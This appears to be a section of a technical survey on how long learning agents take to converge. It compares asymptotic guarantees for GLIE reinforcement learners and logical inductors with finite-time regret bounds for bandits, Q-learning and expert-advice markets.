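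## Why neither condition says how long learning takes

Any GLIE agent can be changed so that it chooses A on each of its first million rounds, whatever its estimates are, and then starts its original rule from scratch. It still tries every action infinitely often and still becomes greedy in the limit, because a finite delay changes neither property. The delay can be any length, so for any round N there is a GLIE agent that hasn't tried B by then, and no theorem that assumes only GLIE can guarantee good estimates by a particular round. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about its own standards of optimality. Any finite number of steps is irrelevant to them, so the agent can be "arbitrarily lazy".

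Logical inductors allow a similar edit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets' prices differ on only finitely many days, either both markets are logical inductors or neither is. Suppose a trader exploits the first market. A second trader can exploit the other by copying the first trader's trades. It runs the same program but gives it the first market's prices for the days on which the two markets differ. It has to store these prices because the program may use them on later days. For example, the program might buy as many shares every day as some sentence cost in cents on day 1. After the last day on which the markets differ, the two traders make the same trades at the same prices, so the difference between their profits stays fixed. A fixed difference can't turn unlimited gains into limited ones, so the second trader exploits its market too.

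This theorem assumes that the list of proved theorems stays the same, but an agent that consults different prices may act differently and so make different sentences true. The edit still works for the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues construct. On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the facts turn out to be. If a designer sets the prices by hand for the first million days, the traders can gain only a finite amount in that time and less than a dollar in total afterward. Their total gain is still bounded, so the market is a logical inductor, even if the designer's prices made the agent output 5 a million times in a row.

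Several theorems show that logical inductors learn correct prices "in a timely manner". This means that for any margin of error, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of the correct price. The definition sets no limit on N. The learning is early only compared with the proofs. If the nth theorem takes 2ⁿ days to prove, the market still prices it close to one dollar on day n, once n is large enough.

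### Sources of delay in reinforcement learning

How long a reinforcement learner takes depends partly on the gap between the actions' values and on how much the payments vary. Suppose action B pays 20 or 0 with equal probability. The average of n payments typically misses the true mean of 10 by about 10/√n. If action A always pays 5, sixteen trials of B bring this error down to 2.5, half the gap between the two actions. If A always pays 9.5, reaching half the gap takes 1,600 trials.

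An agent with a constant ε of 0.1 tries B on one round in twenty while B looks worse, so it needs about 320 rounds for the sixteen trials in the first case and 32,000 rounds for the 1,600 trials in the second. With ε = 0.9/n, the expected number of forced trials reaches sixteen after about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ rounds, and it reaches 1,600 after a number of rounds with more than 1,500 digits. The agent loses less per round when the gap is small, but it can't tell that the gap is small until it has tried B often enough to measure it.

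The distance between states can matter even more. An agent that explores with probability 0.05 finds B in about 20 rounds but needs about 10²⁶ attempts to reach the end of the twenty-step chain. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, observe that simple rules such as epsilon-greedy explore inefficiently in some tasks but perform well in many others, and that practitioners often prefer them. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, cites this dependence on the environment as the reason for judging agents in the limit, since no single finite time would suit every environment.

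A fading schedule adds its own delay. With ε = 0.9/n, an agent that underestimates B tries it with probability 0.45/n on round n. In more than half of runs, the first trial comes within two rounds. But the probability that the agent still hasn't tried B by round n falls only in proportion to n⁻⁰·⁴⁵, so slowly that the average waiting time is infinite. The probability that the agent has tried B reaches 99 per cent after about 9,600 rounds and 99.9 per cent after about 1.6 million. An agent that hasn't tried B in a million rounds has only an even chance of trying it before round 4.7 million.

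The average wait before the agent tries B is infinite for every schedule ε = c/n that Singh and colleagues allow, with c below 1. The agent still tries B infinitely often with probability one, as their theorem requires.

Even an agent that always has enough trials can learn slowly, because the theorem's conditions on step sizes also concern only the limit. For example, in a single state with one action, no reward and γ = 0.9, the true value is 0. If the estimate starts at 10, a step size of 1/n on the nth update meets both conditions, but the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to n⁻⁰·¹ and takes about five billion updates to fall to 1. A constant step size of one half takes 45 updates, but with noisy rewards it would keep the estimate from ever settling.

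### How long a wealthy trader can hold out

In logical induction, an action can keep looking bad even if its payoff has no noise and the agent has tried it several times. How long this lasts depends on how much money the misleading traders have. Suppose an enforcing trader starts with 20 units of money and loses one unit each time the agent explores.

If the trader explores with a fixed probability of 0.01, it goes broke after 2,000 rounds on average. If it explores with probability 1/k on round k, the expected number of explorations in the first n rounds is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which reaches 20 only after about 272 million rounds. The table gives the round at which the expected number of explorations equals the trader's starting money.

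| Trader's starting money | Probability fixed at 0.01 | Probability 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 83 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 12,367 |
| 20 | 2,000 | about 272 million |
| 40 | 4,000 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the trader's money doubles the wait until it goes broke if the exploration rate is fixed, and roughly squares the wait if the rate fades as 1/k. The fading rate also makes the wait much harder to predict. In about two-thirds of runs, the trader with 20 units went broke between rounds 1,550 and 2,450 at the fixed rate, but between rounds 4 million and 20 billion at the fading rate. If the trader bets only on a sparse set of rounds, the density-zero schedule may give that set a weight of 0.01. The set may then need 10⁴³ members before the expected number of explorations in it reaches one.

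The designer usually doesn't know how much money a misleading trader has. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm lists all the efficient traders, runs the kth one with every whole-dollar budget b, and divides the resulting orders by 2 to the power k + b. A trader's influence therefore depends on its place in the list, which is arbitrary.

The same division applies to the traders that correct errors. While Garrabrant's agent keeps outputting 5, a trader can sell shares in "Aₙ = 10" one at a time for at least ε each. In the standard algorithm, all the traders together can never have more than 3 dollars. If the seller is kth in the list and has a budget of one dollar, its profit before the division can't exceed 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. The agent must therefore explore before the seller has made 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹/ε sales. With ε = 0.01, that is about 614,000 sales if the seller is tenth, and about 8 × 10³² if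 it is hundredth.

This bound is finite, but it comes from one particular algorithm, not from the logical induction criterion. It is also only an upper limit, so the agent may explore far sooner. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed the traders in their proof sketches to be simple, and that a cleverer trader could profit from the same errors faster.

### No program can compute the delay for every sentence

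If the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, no program can take any sentence and compute a day after which the sentence's price stays above 50 cents if the axioms prove it, and below 50 cents if they refute it. With such a program, anyone could tell provable sentences from refutable ones by computing that day and looking up a later price, but no program that always finishes can tell them apart.

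If such a program, S, existed, we could write another program, D, that runs S on the sentence "D outputs 0". If S returns "provable", D outputs 1, and if S returns "refutable", D outputs 0. D always stops, and Peano arithmetic can prove what D outputs by following the computation step by step. So S is wrong either way, because the sentence is refutable if S returns "provable" and provable if S returns "refutable".

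Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the bound has to work only for provable sentences. Let f(φ, ε) name a day for every sentence φ, such that if φ is provable, its price stays above 1 − ε after that day. If a program could compute f, two searches running side by side would determine whether any given sentence is provable:

1. Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer yes.
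2. Search for a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If they turn up, answer no.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds, and the second can't because of how f is defined. If φ is unprovable, the first search fails, but the second succeeds because the price of φ converges to less than one dollar. If it converges to 97 cents, for example, then b = 50 works, since the price eventually stays below 98 cents. The searches would therefore always determine correctly whether φ is provable, which is impossible for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

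The proof relies on the price of an unprovable sentence not approaching one dollar. If it did, a trader could sell one share at 50 cents, another at 75, another at 87.5 and so on. If the sentence is true, the trader loses at most 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or one dollar in total. But because the axioms never prove the sentence, all these shares could still be worthless, in which case the trader's gains have no limit.

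The result also rules out a general bound for sequences of sentences, because a sequence can repeat one sentence forever. It doesn't rule out a bound for a particular sequence of decisions. The price of every provable sentence eventually stays above 99 cents, and someone may be able to prove a limit on when that happens by studying the sentence and the market. In the simplest five-and-ten problem, for example, an agent whose prices respect every known proof, as Eisenstat suggested, outputs 10 as soon as the deductive process proves what 10 yields. No method can find such a limit for every sentence, because no program that always finishes can take any sentence and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. Anyone with such a program could tell whether a sentence is provable by checking every proof up to that length.

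Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how much computing time a logical inductor uses each day and how quickly its prices converge, but they leave open how to quantify it. They don't give a definite running time even for their own algorithm, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices.

A reinforcement learner in a finite decision process doesn't face this obstacle. Its designer may not know the gaps, the noise or the distances, but can compute bounds on learning time given limits on these quantities, as researchers have done for many bandit problems and decision processes.

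### What a guarantee about the limit is worth

A guarantee about the limit can look almost worthless when measured by discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, the first 50 rounds carry 99.5 per cent of the weight in the discounted total from round 1, and a GLIE agent may waste all of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out this mismatch between discounting, which gives earlier rewards more weight, and standards that ignore any finite number of rounds. It calls finite guarantees preferable but explains that they are impossible in general environments without further assumptions.

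The guarantee does rule out permanent error, which no experiment can do. Suppose two agents explore with probability 0.9/n for a million rounds, after which one continues and the other stops exploring. No experiment of a million rounds or fewer could distinguish them. In about one run in 800, an agent that underestimates B will not have tried it by then. In those runs, only the agent that keeps exploring will eventually try B.

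Convergence is therefore a useful first test of a design. If a finite-time bound on an agent's error shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, the error must converge to zero. A design that can stay wrong forever can't have such a bound, however good its early results. The test rules out, for example, exploring with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, and exploring only in rounds that are powers of two when an enforcing trader can tell which rounds those are.

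The GLIE theorem covers the agent's behaviour as well as its estimates. Singh and colleagues observe that earlier convergence results for Q-learning gave no useful guidance on how to act during learning. Their results show that an agent's policy can approach optimality while it learns, but they don't bound how much reward it loses during that time.

Asymptotic optimality means less when mistakes are irreversible, because an agent that has ruined its prospects can count as optimal from then on. Cohen and colleagues accept this, arguing that we can still require a learner to make the best of whatever situation it is in. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a serious weakness, since the guarantee applies only to the histories that the agent's own choices produce. *AIXIjs* recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt".

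The guarantee is more useful in *recoverable* environments, where an agent can always make up for earlier mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the expected gap between an agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero in such an environment, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round tends to zero regardless of its early mistakes.

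A stricter condition on the limit wouldn't bound how long learning takes either. Lattimore and Hutter's weak standard lets an agent make serious errors on a vanishing share of rounds. They mention a stronger version that requires the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds. That would exclude an agent that errs on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but it would still permit a million errors at the start. They chose the weakest standard of this kind that they thought made sense, but found even that too strong for some ways of discounting.

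A designer who wants a bound on learning time has to assume something about the environment. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, strong assumptions about the environment's structure can turn some asymptotic guarantees into approximate finite bounds.

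## What it takes to get a finite-time guarantee

A *multi-armed bandit* is a decision problem with one state and a fixed set of actions. Each action gives independent random rewards whose mean the agent doesn't know. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes bandits as the most basic problems in which an agent has to trade off exploration and exploitation. The agent's choices don't affect later rounds, so it only has to find out which action is best.

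The usual measure of its performance is *regret*, the expected reward it loses by not taking the best action on every round. Let Δⱼ be the gap between the best mean reward and the mean reward of action j, and let Tⱼ(n) be the number of times the agent takes action j in n rounds. Then

regret after n rounds = Σ Δⱼ · E[Tⱼ(n)]

so a bound on regret is a bound on how often the agent takes each inferior action. Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.5, action B pays 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise pay 0. An agent that knows B is better but keeps ε at 0.1 still takes A on one round in twenty. Its regret is *linear*, because it grows by 0.005 on every round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, it is *sublinear*, and the average loss per round tends to zero.

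### The least exploration that works

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good agent must try an inferior action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give the limit, for large n, as

E[Tⱼ(n)] ≥ ln n / D(pⱼ‖p\*)

Here pⱼ is the reward distribution of the inferior action, p\* is that of the best action, and D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(pⱼ/p\*) over rewards drawn from pⱼ. D is smaller when the two distributions are more alike. In the example, D is about 0.0204, so the agent must try A about 49 ln n times, or 677 times in a million rounds.

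The limit applies only to agents whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n on every problem of the same kind. An agent that always takes B has no regret in the example, but its regret grows linearly if A is better.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the agent has tried action A m times and seen rewards typical of a mean of 0.5. If A's mean were really just above 0.6, the agent would still see such rewards with probability roughly e^(−mD). Seeing them, it would dismiss the best action and could lose reward on nearly all n rounds. Keeping this expected loss small requires e^(−mD) to be at most about 1/n, so m must be at least about (ln n)/D.

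This makes 1/n the natural limit on how fast exploration can fade. An epsilon-greedy agent that has identified B as better takes A only on exploration rounds. With ε = C/n, that gives about (C/2) ln n trials of A, so C has to be about 98 in the example. A rate of 1/(n ln n) eventually gives too few trials, whatever constant multiplies it. A rate of 1/√n gives enough, but over a trillion rounds the agent tries A a million times when about 1,350 would be enough.

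### A bound for epsilon-greedy exploration

Auer and colleagues prove a finite-time bound for an epsilon-greedy agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose schedule is

εₙ = cK / (d²n), or 1 if that is smaller

The designer chooses the constant c, and d is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap between the best action and an inferior one. If c is large enough, the probability of choosing a given inferior action on round n is at most c/(d²n) plus terms that shrink faster. Over n rounds, these bounds add up to roughly a multiple of ln n, so regret grows logarithmically, which is the slowest growth possible under Lai and Robbins's limit.

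In the proof, the agent chooses A on round n either at random, with probability at most c/(d²n), or because A's average is at least as high as B's. The second case requires one of the averages to be wrong by at least half the gap Δ. After m trials of an action, the probability of an error that large in one direction is at most e^(−mΔ²/2). The schedule makes m grow in proportion to (c/d²) ln n, so this probability falls as a power of n, and faster than 1/n if c is large enough.

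With K = 2, d = 0.1 and c = 5, the schedule is 1,000/n, so the agent chooses at random for the first 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds it explores about 7,900 times and takes A about half of those times, nearly six times as often as Lai and Robbins's limit requires.

| Round | Exploration probability | Upper bound on the probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | no useful bound |
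| 100,000 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.12% |

(The printed proof counts the random trials after the first phase at twice their true number. Correcting this halves two exponents, so a c of 10 rather than 5 is needed to cover every possible d, though 5 is still enough for d = 0.1. The table uses the corrected bound.)

Unlike GLIE, this theorem gives a round by which the agent will have nearly stopped making mistakes, but it requires the designer to know d. If the designer only knows that the gap is at least 0.01, the phase of random choice lasts 100,000 rounds.

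Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven bandit problems, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. They gave the agent the true gap and searched for the best c separately for each problem. With this tuning, epsilon-greedy was almost always the best method. Its performance fell quickly with other values of c, however, and no single value worked reasonably well on every problem. It also did worse when there were many inferior actions of different quality, because it explores the worst action as often as the second best.

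Their alternative, UCB1, needs no d. On each round it takes the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln n / number of trials of that action)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. On round one million, it is about 0.53 for an action tried 100 times and 0.05 for one tried 10,000 times. An action's bonus grows until the agent tries it again, so the agent explores without a schedule. This principle is called *optimism* because the agent treats each action as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. In the example, the theorem limits UCB1's regret over a million rounds to about 1,106, compared with 100,000 for an agent that always takes A.

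### How GLIE schedules can lose too much

Schedules 0.9/n and 1,000/n both satisfy GLIE, but their regret can be very different. In the choice between rewards of 5 and 10, exploring with probability 0.9/n adds only about 32 to regret over a million rounds. But an agent that initially underestimates B also waits an average of about 2,245 of those rounds before first trying B, which adds about 11,000 to its regret.

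That expected loss grows as N⁰·⁵⁵, where N is the number of rounds. In general, with ε = C/n and two actions, the probability that the agent still hasn't tried B by round n falls as n^(−C/2), so the expected loss grows as N^(1−C/2) if C is below 2. At C = 2, the loss grows logarithmically. When payments are noisy, one trial may not be enough, and C has to be larger.

The Boltzmann schedule of Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues can fail in the opposite way, by exploring too much. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, remark that its regret can grow at least as fast as N^(1−α) for any small positive α. In the earlier example with estimates of 10, 9 and 0, α is 0.1. Even if every estimate is correct, the agent takes the action with the estimate of 9 about 218,000 times in a million rounds.

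Raising the greediness β more aggressively can lead to linear regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that even an agent that already knows the mean rewards needs β to grow at about ln n / Δ to keep its regret logarithmic. With a gap Δ of 0.1, that is 10 ln n. But they construct bandit problems in which any schedule that stays above 2 ln n from the start has linear regret.

In one such problem, A always pays 0.5 and B pays 1 with probability 0.6. Suppose the agent tries each action once and then uses β = 10 ln n. If B's first payment is 0, the odds of trying B again on round n are 1 to n⁵. In about 40 per cent of runs, B pays 0 on its first trial and the agent never tries it again. This happens because the agent gives an average of one payment the same weight as an average of a thousand.

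Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say their result rules out every monotone schedule. Their proofs cover less than that, and the successful schedule they construct is itself monotone. It keeps β at 1 for a long initial phase and then switches to roughly ln n / Δ, which requires knowing both the gap and the total number of rounds. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the initial phase lasts about 120,000 rounds. The regret bound is then about 122,000, which is more than the agent would lose by taking the worse action every time.

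The better remedy adds random noise to each action's average and shrinks the noise as the agent tries that action more. Its regret is of order K ln²N / Δ, and it doesn't require knowing the gap Δ or the number of rounds N. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) keeps the ordinary Boltzmann rule but inserts phases of pure exploration that lengthen over time. Its regret is of order K (ln N)^(1+α), for any positive α the designer chooses.

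### Finding distant rewards

When there are many states, the agent may have to reach a particular state before it can try the action it needs to learn about. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are *undirected*, because they don't use a record of which states and actions the agent has already tried. In a chain of ten two-action choices where the agent's estimates favor the wrong action each time, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 needs an expected 20¹⁰ episodes, or about 10¹³, to find the reward at the end, and each further choice multiplies that number by 20.

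In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), Kearns and Singh proved that an agent can learn to act near-optimally without needing exponential time. Their algorithm, E³, counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the outcomes to build a model of the environment. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it treats the state as known. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.

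In a known state, the agent plans with its model. Either some policy that stays among the known states is nearly optimal, or some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon. If no policy of the first kind is good enough, the agent follows one of the second kind. Each visit to an unknown state adds to the counts there, and a finite environment needs only a limited number of such visits. The total time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the length of the planning horizon and the required accuracy.

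Suppose that actions in the chain of ten choices have fixed effects and a wrong action ends the episode. An agent that remembers what it has tried makes each mistake at most once, so it finds the reward by the eleventh episode. To do this, it needs a model, a planning procedure and a limit on the number of states so that it can decide when a state is known.

Optimistic versions of Q-learning don't need the model. They count visits to each state-action pair and add a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, much as UCB1 does. They need an upper limit on the rewards to make the initial estimates and bonuses large enough. An untried action at the end of the chain then keeps a high estimate. Updates carry that estimate back towards the start, until the greedy action in every earlier state leads towards the untried one. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic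 Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods achieve regret of order √N in discounted problems.

### Rates for Q-learning with fixed exploration

Most finite-time results for ordinary Q-learning assume that the agent chooses its actions by a fixed policy, so its estimates don't affect what it tries. Even then, learning can be slow. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, analysed an agent whose state-action pairs come from a fixed distribution and whose step size is one over the number of visits. Let R be the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. If γ is above 1/2 and R(1 − γ) is below 1/2, the error after t rounds is at most of order

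1 / t^(R(1−γ))

With γ = 0.9 and all pairs equally common, the bound falls as t⁻⁰·¹, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. If the rarest pair is ten times rarer than the most common one, it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as many. The theorem does not cover GLIE agents. Szepesvári notes that its conditions fail if the agent's actions become optimal in the limit, because the frequency of inferior actions then falls to zero.

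Much of this delay comes from the step size. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that the learning time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) with steps of 1/t, but grows only polynomially with steps of 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1. In the earlier one-action example, steps of 1/n needed about five billion updates, while steps of 1/n^0.7 need about 900. These larger steps still satisfy both of the GLIE theorem's step-size conditions.

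A newer result, which Chi quotes in her lecture notes, puts the number of rounds needed for an error of at most ξ at about

1 / (μ(1 − γ)⁵ξ²) + t / (μ(1 − γ))

where μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair and t is the time the process takes to settle into its long-run pattern. With γ = 0.9, μ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.1, the first term is a billion. Chi points out that μ can be exponentially small. In the chain of ten choices, undirected exploration makes it about 10⁻¹³ or less, so a bound that looks polynomial still hides an exponential wait.

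### Rates when the policy changes

Researchers have only recently extended finite-time bounds to Q-learning agents whose exploration depends on their own changing estimates. Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy can get from every state to every other. Their agent chooses uniformly at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax policy with a fixed temperature. With a constant step size, its expected squared error shrinks geometrically to a level roughly proportional to the step size. With a small enough step size, the expected error falls below ξ in about 1/ξ² rounds.

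This is the same dependence on ξ as under a fixed policy, but exploration matters much more. The bound contains the factor

(number of actions / ε)^(4r + 2)

where r is a number of steps within which the agent could get from any state to any other. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and r = 10, the factor is about 4 × 10⁵⁴. The chain of ten choices needed about 10¹³ episodes to find the reward once, so the bound is probably very loose, but both numbers grow exponentially with distance.

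Nanda and Chen also bound how far the agent's policy falls short of optimal. Even with perfect estimates, their bound on the squared shortfall includes the term 12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this term allows a shortfall of about 35, but rewards between −1 and 1 already limit the shortfall to 20. Reducing the 35 to 1 requires ε below 0.003, which makes the exploration factor even larger.

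Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let exploration fade and bound regret directly. They define each round's regret as the difference between the best discounted value available from the agent's current state and the value it will actually obtain, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the scale of a single reward. They describe their bounds as the first for classical Q-learning in discounted problems without optimism or bonuses.

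For a combination of epsilon-greedy and softmax, the paper's best schedule reduces ε at a rate close to n⁻⁰·¹. With high probability at every N, the regret over N rounds is then at most about N⁰·⁹/(1 − γ)³, ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the average loss per round is about 1,000 × N⁻⁰·¹. If the omitted constants equal 1, this bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after 10³⁰ rounds.

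For pure Boltzmann exploration, the bound depends on the gap between action values. The proof requires greediness to grow slowly, as b ln n, with b at most 0.0125 when γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0.1, the bound grows almost linearly, as N⁰·⁹⁹⁹⁴.

These exponents assume that the frequency of the rarest state-action pair is proportional to the probability of a single exploratory action. That is reasonable if the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, but not if it can reach some state only through a series of exploratory choices. Under a shared schedule of about n⁻⁰·¹, the agent would make twenty such choices in a row only finitely often, so the regret bound can't hold for a misleading chain of that length. Nanda and Chen's bound covers such chains because it keeps ε fixed and includes the distance in its exponent.

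Singh, Chandak and colleagues ask whether the rate could improve to N^(2/3), which epsilon-greedy can achieve in bandits without knowing the gap. In a bandit, the agent explores with probability n^(−1/3) in round n, which adds about N^(2/3) regret over N rounds. Each action then gets about N^(2/3) trials, so the estimates are wrong by about N^(−1/3), and acting on them adds about another N^(2/3) regret.

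Both analyses use softmax instead of the exact greedy action because the proofs need the policy to change smoothly with the estimates. Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning with exact epsilon-greedy exploration and leave it for future work.

Recent bounds for SARSA also require smoothness. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* gives finite-time bounds for linear SARSA with constant and decreasing step sizes, assuming a Lipschitz policy. The paper's modified update permits larger steps. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a single agent's expected squared error shrinks geometrically to a level set by the step size, the noise and the time the process takes to settle. Reaching an error of ξ again takes about 1/ξ² updates. Neither result guarantees convergence to the optimal values, so neither bounds how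 long a GLIE agent takes to become nearly optimal.

### Traders with known starting wealth

A comparable guarantee for logical induction would need a limit on how much money the misleading traders have relative to those who are right. *Prediction with expert advice*, a branch of learning theory, provides one way to set such a limit. A forecaster takes a weighted average of the probabilities given by a fixed list of experts, then multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome. In market terms, each expert is a trader, its weight is its share of the money, and the weighted average is the price.

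Suppose such a market prices the claim "outputting 10 yields 1" in the five-and-ten problem. One trader starts with a share w of the money and always gives the claim a probability of 1. The market updates only when the agent outputs 10. The product of the market's prices over those rounds is an average of the individual traders' corresponding products, weighted by their starting money, so it never falls below w.

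Each time the agent outputs 10 while the price is below 0.5, the product falls by at least half. If w is 0.01, this can happen at most six times, because seven halvings would reduce the product to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. If the agent explores with probability 0.01 by tossing a coin that no trader can predict, the expected number of rounds on which 10 looks worse than 5 is at most 6/0.01 = 600. This bound covers the entire infinite future, whichever rounds the misleading traders bet on.

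A designer who knows that the agent will face a million decisions can choose ε to balance the loss from exploration against the loss from wrong prices. With ε at about 0.0024, the expected total loss is at most about 2,450. In general, the bound grows as √N, where N is the number of decisions. But a bound on total loss doesn't guarantee good choices on every efficiently computable set of rounds. The traders could still keep 10 looking bad in every round whose number is a power of two, since there are only twenty such rounds in the first million.

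The argument also works for noisy payoffs. Suppose that one trader, whose share is w, always knows the true probability that outputting 10 will yield 1. Then the expected sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true probability and the price is at most ln(1/w) over all rounds on which the agent outputs 10. Each price that is wrong by at least δ adds at least 2δ² to that sum. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the agent outputs 10 at such prices at most about 230 times on average, so the expected number of rounds with such prices is at most about 23,000 when ε is 0.01. Both bounds are proportional to ln(1/w) and to 1/δ², and the number of trials in a bandit depends on the gap in the same way.

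Unlike a logical inductor, this market only has to withstand the traders on its list, and the bound requires one of them to be right. The agent must also learn the result of each exploration round before it sets the next price, and an output of 10 must yield the same whether it is exploratory or deliberate. The proof that no program can compute a convergence time for every provable sentence doesn't apply here, because these assumptions exclude sentences that no listed trader gets right or whose results take too long to arrive.

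A longer list makes it more likely that one of the traders is right. With a million equally rich traders, the limit on costly exploration rounds rises only from six to nineteen, but the market must run all million every round. In an infinite list, the kth trader could have a share of 2⁻ᵏ, which would put the limit at k, but the designer would then have to know a correct trader's position in the list.

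The work on logical-induction agents discussed earlier doesn't prove a bound of this kind on how long an agent's decisions can stay wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives its traders definite budgets, but their convergence theorems are asymptotic. Oesterheld and colleagues' auction comes closer because its allowances limit total overpayment after any number of rounds, but its guarantee of good rewards also holds only in the limit. A full counterpart to the bandit theorems would have to handle late results and the errors in conditional estimates of rare actions.
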